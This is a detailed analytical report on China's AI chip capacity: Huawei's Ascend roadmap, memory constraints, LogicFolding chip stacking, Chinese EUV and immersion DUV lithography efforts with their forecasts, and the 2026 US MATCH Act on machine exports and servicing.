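The memory gap narrows as CXMT expands and its yield improves, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte widens because Nvidia's logic is improving much faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB of memory, slightly less than the 288 GB Huawei planned for the Ascend 960, but will be more than nine times as fast. Extra memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it does now, because each gigabyte would go into a weaker chip than Nvidia's.

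Using Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI chips in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, its output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's, so Huawei would be less far behind on tasks that depend mainly on moving data.

The 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the EUV controls, because even if SMIC could print logic as dense as TSMC's, Huawei would still lack the memory to go with it. The controls matter more to the forecast for 2028, when per-chip performance accounts for more of the gap.

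Epoch AI considered an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. This rough calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, and that the chip doubles its predecessor's performance.

### The Ascend roadmap

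Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the specifications that Huawei announced in September 2025. A PFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations a second, and FP4 is a 4-bit format that is faster but less precise than FP8.

| Chip | Planned for | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
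| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

The Ascend 980 should follow in 2029 and the Ascend 990, the first with LogicFolding, around 2030.

Huawei plans to double performance from the 950 to the 960, and again from the 960 to the 970. Little of this can come from denser transistors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both the 950 and the 960 on N+3, and the 970 probably on N+4, which would be about 20% denser. Huawei would have to find the remaining factor of about 3.3 elsewhere, mainly by using larger dies or more dies per package. If all of it came from extra silicon, each wafer would yield fewer than a third as many chips, and the computing power from each wafer would rise by only 20%.

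On 17 September 2026 Huawei announced that the first version of the 960, the 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the training version, is three quarters ahead of schedule, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The 960PR will have twice the FP4 performance previously expected, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026).

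These changes make one of Epoch AI's forecasts out of date. It expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's at FP4 (35 PFLOPS for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 for the Ascend 950). If the 960PR reaches 8 PFLOPS, twice the figure Huawei gave in 2025, the gap in late 2027 would be about 4.4 times. But the reported doubling applies to FP4, and H100-equivalents depend on FP8 performance, which may improve less. An earlier launch also doesn't increase the supply of memory. Peddie reported that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand.

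### What folding does to the density gap

Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which is about twice as dense as SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead until 2030. Nvidia will also stack logic, and will do so in AI chips sooner than Huawei. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly have at least two layers of logic, and Epoch AI assumes TSMC will make them on A16, a 1.6 nm-class process.

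The table gives equivalent densities on the standard measure:

| Year | Nvidia (MTr/mm²) | Huawei (MTr/mm²) | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin, one layer: 224 | Ascend 950, one layer: 113 | 2.0 times |
| 2028 | Feynman, two layers: over 500 | Ascend 970, one layer: 137 | over 3.6 times |
| 2030, partial folding | Feynman: over 500 | Ascend 990: 210 | about 2.4 times |
| 2030, two full layers | Feynman: over 500 | Ascend 990: 274 | about 1.8 times |
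| 2030, two full layers | Feynman's successor: about 590 | Ascend 990: 274 | about 2.2 times |

The rows for 2030 are illustrations and assume that SMIC makes the Ascend 990 on N+4. "Partial folding" gives it the same 53.5% density gain that Huawei reported for its first folded phone chip. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia could be shipping Feynman's successor by 2030. The last row assumes that this chip has two layers made on TSMC's 1.4 nm process, at 295 MTr/mm² each.

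Folding makes a large difference to Huawei, but mostly by offsetting Nvidia's gains from its own stacking. It brings the gap back to its 2026 level of about two times. If SMIC had its proposed N+5 process ready by 2031, two full layers would give 328 MTr/mm² and reduce the gap with Feynman's successor to 1.8 times.

Huawei could compare somewhat better if Nvidia used an older process for one of Feynman's layers, as AMD does in its MI450X. But even the MI450X has 3.4 times the density of an unfolded chip on N+4. The density comparison also leaves out the energy that Nvidia's smaller transistors save, which matters more in AI chips than in phones.

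The effect on Huawei's total output is harder to estimate. Suppose that performance rose in proportion to density, with no loss to heat, yield or waiting for memory. The 12 to 18 million H100e in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 would become 18 to 28 million with partial folding, or 24 to 36 million with two full layers. These are upper limits, because SMIC would need up to twice as much working silicon for the same number of chips. Huawei may also need folding to keep doubling performance with each generation, in which case its roadmap already includes the gain.

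Stacking could also help with memory. In today's AI chips, data enters and leaves a logic die through its edges. Doubling each side of a die quadruples its area and computing power but only doubles its edge length, so each unit of computing power has half as much room for connections. A second layer of logic makes this worse because it adds computing power but no edge. Bonding memory directly above or below the logic would avoid the problem, since the connections could cover the whole face of the die. Huawei has already done something like this with the caches in its phone chip.

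Chinese companies are well placed to try. China has been strong in chip assembly and packaging for decades, and equipment orders suggest that it is preparing to do more bonding. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Its machines are also used for other kinds of stacked chips, so these sales are only weak evidence about LogicFolding. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Achieving good yields with large stacked dies remains the greater difficulty.

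### Larger clusters, more power and better software

Huawei's main way of competing with Nvidia until 2030 is to connect more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 in one rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects 8,192. On paper, it has about 17 times the FP4 performance of a rack of 72 Nvidia B300 chips.

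In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all are communicating at once. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and 8 groups in a SuperPoD, and traffic between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. The system therefore works best when software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

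Systems with thousands of chips suit some AI models well, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts at a time. Spreading those parts across the chips gives the model more memory and leaves each chip with less to do. The messages between chips are also very short (Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long), so the capacity of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge their performance.

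Huawei is also improving the links between chips. Its next system, built with the Ascend 960, places the components that convert electrical signals to light beside the processors. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claims that this is a first for such a system and that the system can handle models with up to 10 trillion parameters. But the system joins 4,096 chips instead of the 15,488 originally planned, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. An expert in the report blamed shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM. Huawei may also have found a network of 15,488 chips too hard to run efficiently. Even if each chip had twice the FP4 performance first planned, the smaller system would have only about half the planned total.

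China has abundant electricity to compensate for inefficient chips, but neither more power nor better networking increases the number of chips it can make. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire said that US government analysts had assumed China could link its chips without losing performance, so good results from CloudMatrix did not change their conclusions. The important question was how many systems Huawei could build. Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e also does not deduct network losses. The 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips it estimates for 2026 would be enough for only 39 SuperPoDs.

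The hardware figures don't account for software, which could make a large difference. Epoch AI notes that one program for running AI models produced almost five times as much text per second as another on the same Nvidia rack. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Export controls may gradually improve CANN by pushing more Chinese developers to use it and report its faults. This could raise the performance of chips Huawei has already sold, a gain that production figures would not include.

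### How much computing power China needs

CSIS argues that China only has to concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to train a leading model, and doesn't need to match the United States' national total. It estimated that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, including foreign ones, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. The estimated Chinese total was enough to match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep up as they grew to 500,000.

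Epoch AI's figures are compatible with this argument. According to McGuire, the largest data centre in December 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which perform about as much arithmetic as H100s. Huawei's output for 2026 could in theory fill three such data centres, or nearly two without the 950PR, whose slow memory makes it poorly suited to training. McGuire himself told ChinaTalk that China might be able to support one serious competitor if it gave a single company most of its chips. Other Chinese companies would then have few chips left for running models, and their customers would have to wait or use worse models.

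CSIS expects concentrating chips to stop working as a strategy once training a single model takes millions of them, perhaps by 2030. Growth rates support this: if the computing power used for training kept growing 4.2 times a year, it would be over 300 times as great in 2030 as in 2026, while Huawei's output would grow 14- to 20-fold in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. But training is unlikely to grow that fast for long, since Epoch AI expects even Nvidia's output to grow only about fourfold between 2026 and 2028. The more that growth slows, the longer China can compete with a small share of the world's chips.

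### Assumptions that would change the result

Some assumptions matter much more than others:

| Scenario | Computing power | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, median estimate | 0.88 million H100e | 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million H100e | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million H100e | 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million H100e | 12–18% of the 2028 level |
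| 2026, plus three million Nvidia H200s | about 3.9 million H100e | 17% |

**Yield.** Epoch AI assumes that memory limits production until 2028, so a better yield at SMIC would add few chips before then. A worse yield could reduce output if it left SMIC unable to make enough logic for the available memory. Yield matters more after memory stops being the limit. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to equal Nvidia's output in 2027. If 30% of dies worked, 75% of packages succeeded and half of the wafers went to AI chips, this would take 11 million wafers a year. TSMC makes about 17 million wafers a year of all kinds. Even if SMIC doubled its yield to 60%, China would need 5.5 million, so yield alone cannot close the gap.

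More memory would have the largest effect in the next two years. Epoch AI already assumes that Chinese HBM makers will expand quickly and improve their yields, so if CXMT's yield stayed near its present 20% to 30%, Huawei's output in 2028 could fall short of 1 million H100e. Smuggled memory could raise output, but the scenario in the table would require over $40 billion worth, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Huawei could also put slower memory in more of its chips, as it did with the 950PR, though its published plans do not include this.

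If the US government permits Nvidia to sell chips to China, it could change the result faster than any Chinese factory. The H200 counts as about one H100e, so three million of them would provide more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's entire output in 2026. McGuire estimated that China could not make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025.

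The sales also need Beijing's consent, and China stopped H200s at its border after Washington had approved them. Before that, McGuire had written that China was almost certainly refusing a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, as a tactic to get better ones. If China is blocking the H200 for the same reason, it could lift the block whenever the terms suited it.

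## China's attempts to build its own lithography machines

Export controls can keep EUV machines from China only until it builds its own, which would end its dependence on ASML for the finest patterns. LogicFolding gets more out of immersion machines, but Chinese factories still buy those from ASML.

China is also trying to build immersion DUV machines, which would let SMIC make more of the chips it already makes, while EUV machines would let it make better ones. LogicFolding increases the need for immersion machines.

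### Richard Yu on EUV

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, met foreign reporters on 29 September 2026, two days before the Mate 90 launch. According to Huawei's 6 October summary, reported in IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026), Yu said that EUV machines are key to making advanced chips and that China is developing them but relies on DUV for now. He described LogicFolding as a way to improve chips when access to some technologies is restricted. Reuters' account, in AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026), uses the milder word "valuable" for EUV but otherwise agrees.

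Yu's answer shows that Huawei still wants EUV and regards LogicFolding as a way of coping without it. The May announcement could easily be read as saying that Huawei no longer needed the machines, because Huawei promised density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process and He Tingbo told reporters that the company could make significant progress without EUV. The two statements are compatible, since a company with EUV could stack denser layers and print each of them in fewer passes.

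Yu runs the phone business, not the chip division, and gave no date for a Chinese machine. But Huawei gains if Americans believe that the controls have failed, so its admission that it lacks an important machine is more credible than a boast. *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, had argued in July that China could not compete in the long run by using multiple patterning with low yields. Zeiss profits from EUV, but Huawei also considers EUV important and does not profit from it.

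Yu also told reporters that China's advanced chipmaking capacity was very limited and that Huawei's phone chips and Ascend AI chips had to share it. More immersion machines could ease that shortage even without progress on EUV.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The report relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. The team, which included former ASML engineers, finished the prototype in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip.

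The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team made its own many times larger to get more power. The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the researchers could not obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes. A state institute in Changchun had fed the EUV light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

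Many of the parts were foreign. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon of Japan. These sources may be enough for one prototype but are unlikely to support a production line.

The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The government's target was to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Commercial production would come later. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips followed in 2019.

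Little has emerged about the project since. In September, TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still relied on the Reuters report to describe its progress. Yu's remark that China is developing EUV machines fits that account. Chinese media had claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed this.

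A group at Tsinghua University is also working on a different EUV light source, a particle accelerator that would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. Tom's Hardware describes it as still an academic project.

### Chinese immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, was long China's main hope for lithography. It built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost none of these machines, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by AI Futures Project and The Substrate. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive at a Chinese toolmaker said that one customer's SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in the factory.

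SMEE has also been developing an immersion machine for 28 nm chips. SMEE said in 2026 that a customer was completing its final checks of the machine, according to a post on a Chinese financial site cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). This evidence is weak, and earlier rumours of a finished 28 nm machine came to nothing.

A newer Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, seems to have moved faster. It grew out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the Financial Times says has close ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, which hoped to begin mass production as early as 2027.

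In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day, Potkin's Reuters article *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna and reported that it had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

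The Financial Times reported a higher figure in September, saying Yuliangsheng would produce 12 machines by the end of 2026. The two reports may describe the same programme, since Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share staff and an address. China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, or about 45 a year, so even 12 would be only about a quarter of a year's imports.

It is also unclear how well the machines work. A "28 nm machine" may not align its patterns accurately enough for 7 nm chips. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* says SMIC was testing the machine for 7 nm chips. TrendForce, summarizing the same Financial Times report, wrote that the tests were on less complex chips for now, with advanced AI chips as the eventual aim. TrendForce's account is more plausible for a new machine.

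These machines still contain important foreign parts. Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, according to the Financial Times' sources, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The sources suggested the lenses could have come from China's secondary market. If so, the supply of used lenses would limit how many machines Yuliangsheng can build until Chinese suppliers catch up. Huawei's investment arm, Habo, has put money into Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to help them catch up.

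*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing "a project management role in China's DUV push". China needs such a coordinator because many organizations there are working on advanced lithography; American Affairs counts about thirty. Rival projects protect against the failure of any one, but they also divide engineers and money. The merging of teams at Aishengna suggests the government now wants fewer, larger efforts.

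### Stockpiles and secondhand parts

Chinese chipmakers have gained time by stockpiling foreign machines. In 2024 they bought €8.92 billion of equipment from ASML, or 41% of its system sales that year, according to Nikkei Asia. They also bought nearly $34 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan between 2020 and 2024. Most of this was legal. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment from China, and that foreign toolmakers had continued to supply large amounts of other capable machines.

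China's buying has since slowed. Its share of ASML's system sales fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce.

SMIC and other chipmakers have also upgraded older ASML immersion machines with sensors and other parts from secondary channels, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. The upgrades could raise output without new machines, but they depend on a continuing supply of parts.

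The stockpile can help Chinese toolmakers because engineers can take foreign machines apart to learn how they work, and some companies buy machines for that purpose. In Shenzhen, a team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates get a bonus for every component they reassemble successfully. But the stockpile also reduces demand for Chinese machines. A ban on ASML servicing the stockpiled machines would weaken this effect.

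### Why the machines are hard to copy

An EUV light source must also be powerful enough for volume production, because a weak one takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML needed eight years to make its own source powerful enough. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese source would be meaningful progress if it was powerful and reliable and did not cause too much contamination. Koch thought this was only a matter of time, since China already knows that EUV works.

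The optics may take longer. Each mirror in an EUV machine takes months to make. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system of the newest EUV machine has about 65,000 parts, takes a year to produce, and took 25 years to develop with ASML. Engineers who leave ASML can bring knowledge of the design, but not Zeiss's ability to polish mirrors.

The stage, which holds the wafer and moves it between exposures, is another obstacle. The stage in ASML's newest machine positions the wafer to within a nanometre, and checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. Good stages are especially important for Chinese immersion machines because of multiple patterning.

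The machine's more than 100,000 parts then have to work together. Fouquet told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source usually have no idea how the optics work, so China would have to recruit specialists in many fields to rebuild the whole machine. A single missing material can also hold up production. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for the main types of DUV lithography and have barely begun work on those for EUV, according to the AI Futures Project.

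Experience in working factories may be the hardest thing to copy. Engineers find many faults only by running thousands of wafers and measuring the errors, then correct the machine's hardware and software. ASML did this with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which also invested in the company during more than a decade of unprofitable EUV development. Chinese toolmakers have fewer machines in use, so they collect less data. Their customers also have low yields on advanced chips, which makes it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a defect.

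Chinese chipmakers have started to accept lower yields while domestic toolmakers learn. According to Nikkei Asia, SMIC and CXMT continued trials of Chinese equipment despite significant yield losses. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura said chipmakers share data from foreign machines to help Chinese suppliers tune their own. Data from ASML's machines in China therefore helps these suppliers develop possible replacements.

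### Forecasts

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which assumes China will need about as long as ASML did. It counts only machines in large-scale commercial use and calculates the dates in two ways.

One method starts from the Shenzhen prototype, which the forecast treats as roughly equal to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that interval to 2025, when the Chinese team finished its prototype, gives 2037 to 2039. The other method counts from the start of development. The global industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm chips. The same period would end in 2038 if serious Chinese work started in 2015, or in 2044 if it started in 2021.

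For immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, the same methods give ranges of 2033 to 2036 and 2032 to 2038. The forecast predates the July reports about Aishengna, but those reports do not contradict it, because a few 28 nm machines in trials are far from large-scale 7 nm production.

The bank UBS is more optimistic about immersion machines. According to TrendForce, it expects China to produce them in high volume within two to five years but thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten. UBS based this partly on Chinese patents and judged China's abilities to be about where ASML's were in 2004. Its date for immersion machines may be earlier because machines can be in volume production without being good enough for 7 nm chips.

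ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet said in 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030, and assumes this in its forecast of Huawei's chips.

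| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese targets | Mass production from 2027 | Working chips by 2028, or 2030 according to people close to the project |
| UBS | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Epoch AI | After 2030 for advanced machines | After 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production around 2035 | Large-scale 5 nm production in the late 2030s or later |
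| ASML | – | China 10 to 15 years behind without EUV |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. China could make a working chip on its prototype in 2030 and still need until the late 2030s for large-scale production. ASML took well over a decade to get from the first of these to the second.

China may develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, because it can skip ASML's dead ends, such as using xenon in the light source before settling on tin. China also has former ASML employees, large state funds and factories that need the machines far more than ASML's first customers did. AI could shorten the work too, since EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, but it cannot replace all the physical tests. The AI Futures Project calls the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty. But Chinese suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and the project still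 has to replace the foreign parts in its prototype.

The late 2030s is a reasonable central estimate for large-scale Chinese EUV production, but it is based only on ASML's history and could be wrong by several years. Huawei's target for density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process is 2031, so it will probably have to meet that target with immersion machines. Chinese-made immersion machines could help by 2031 if UBS is right.

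The export controls could lose some of their effect before Chinese EUV machines are commercially competitive. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that a Chinese machine was highly unlikely to compete with ASML's but would be "good enough for China". The government could pay for a slow machine with poor yields if it wanted a small number of chips for military use. To supply Chinese AI companies, it would need many reliable machines, and ASML's history suggests that this stage would take the longest to reach.

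## June to December 2026: the proposal to control older machines and their servicing

SMIC prints all its advanced chips, folded or not, on imported immersion DUV machines, most of them from ASML. The lack of EUV makes each layer less dense than TSMC's, but it does not limit how many layers SMIC can print. With enough immersion machines, China can partly compensate for the lower density by stacking layers or making more chips. In 2026 the US Congress considered restricting these older machines and their servicing by ASML engineers.

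LogicFolding makes immersion machines matter more. At the defect rate assumed earlier for the Kirin 9050 Pro, each working chip takes 2.2 times as much silicon as a single-layer one. A factory with a fixed number of machines would make fewer than half as many chips if it switched to folded ones, though the real drop would be a little smaller because the lower layer needs fewer passes. If the number of machines were limited, Huawei would have to make fewer chips to make them denser.

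But the bill that would impose this limit is older than LogicFolding. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, more than seven weeks before He Tingbo's keynote. Sterling reported for Reuters that the bill's sponsors wanted to restrict tools that China has to import, above all immersion DUV machines. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, says DUV lithography is the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. A few US and allied companies make the machines, and their engineers have to service them constantly.

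### What the bill would do

The MATCH Act has two original texts, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both contain controls on types of machine and controls on particular factories.

The controls on machines would apply to the whole of China. They would cover every immersion DUV machine, and the House text specifies that this is regardless of overlay, which the Dutch government has used to decide which machines need a licence. They would also cover tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias (TSVs), cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools, and anything that already needs a US licence for all of China, including parts as well as whole machines. Officials would refuse licences as a matter of policy, except for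 existing factories that belong to foreign companies.

Officials would also have to look every year for other equipment that China cannot make in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Under the Senate text, volume is sufficient if it meets 75% of the demand from China and the other listed countries, which include Russia and Iran, and quality is comparable if chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. The 5 to 12 immersion machines that Chinese companies planned to make in 2026 would fall well short of the 75% threshold, regardless of their quality.

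The controls on factories cover almost anything a listed site might buy from abroad. The list includes Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and all plants of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and their affiliates and partners. It also includes Chinese toolmakers, which would be unable to buy foreign parts for their lithography machines. Both texts extend US law to any foreign product that contains a chip presumed to be made with American tools or technology, which in practice means any machine with electronics.

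Both texts would end servicing at the listed factories. They define servicing broadly enough to include repairs, calibration, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice on adjusting the process.

The United States can apply these rules to American companies at once. For ASML and its Japanese counterparts, the bill sets a timetable:

1. As soon as the bill becomes law, US officials start talks with the countries that supply the equipment.
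2. After 90 days, they tell Congress which countries have adopted matching controls.
3. After 150 days, they certify whether each country has done so. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a country is taking concrete steps.
4. If a country has not aligned, the Commerce Department extends US controls to its equipment, either directly or by restricting the use of American components inside it.
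5. If the country aligns later, the United States can lift these controls, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has weakened its own.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the extension. Chinese factories could stockpile during those months, a risk noted in both texts. The Dutch government could prevent much of the stockpiling, since it already licenses the immersion machines that Chinese chipmakers most want.

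The fourth step relies on the power over foreign chipmaking machines that BIS claimed in December 2024. BIS exempted allied countries, and the bill would in effect order it to end that exemption for any supplier country that does not align with US controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the United States could fine a company that disobeyed, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML could hardly ignore that threat, because it makes important parts of its machines in the United States.

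### The House and Senate versions

ChinaTalk says the two versions are identical in substance and differ mainly in tone, with the Senate putting more weight on incentives for allies. This is roughly true of the original texts, but the House soon changed its version. On 16 April Freifeld reported for Reuters that Baumgartner had written a narrower substitute after the first version alarmed the industry.

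| | House, original | House, April substitute | Senate, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV sales to China | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, denied as policy | Licence, no policy of denial | Licence, denied as policy |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Barred | No countrywide control | Barred |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Deadline kept | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
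| Expiry | After five years | Not reported | None |

The substitute would also bar foreign companies from selling to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC plants that are not allowed to use American tools. Freifeld does not mention Hua Hong or Huawei among the companies covered. Leaving out Hua Hong would matter because SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. Hua Hong still could not have bought new immersion machines, but it might have kept access to other foreign equipment and to servicing.

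The original texts also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the House text, officials must extend US controls unless they can certify that every ally has aligned. Under the Senate text, they extend controls to a country only after certifying that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could put off certifying this, and the Senate text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

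### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, after a further amendment from Baumgartner, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Bills on export controls often stop at this point, so supporters looked for a larger bill to attach the measure to. They chose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

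In mid-July, senators agreed to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, an article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026). By 15 October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, Cooper and Burke (2026) wrote in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* for the American Enterprise Institute.

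The last obstacle among congressional leaders was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, and that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

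On 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was still not law. Congress was aiming to vote on the defence bill before its year-end recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Negotiators can still remove provisions late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep an earlier chip bill out of the defence package.

The compromise on servicing gives much of the decision back to the administration. Under the Senate's original text, officials would have had to refuse service licences. If the final law only requires a licence, BIS could approve routine repairs, refuse them at SMIC's most advanced plants, or change its policy as part of a trade deal with China.

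### Why its sponsors want it

The bill's main Senate sponsors are Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, also supports it. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the bill addresses two gaps: Chinese companies get around restrictions through subsidiaries and front companies, and allied companies sell and service tools that American companies may not. The affiliates rule narrowed the first gap for only six weeks in 2025 before BIS suspended it. The second has annoyed American toolmakers since October 2022, when they had to withdraw their staff from advanced Chinese factories while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron stayed.

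Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further, saying in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That is too strong, because China would still have the machines it has already bought. John Moolenaar was more careful, telling the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Fouquet also fears a Chinese competitor, but he thinks refusing to sell would produce one sooner.

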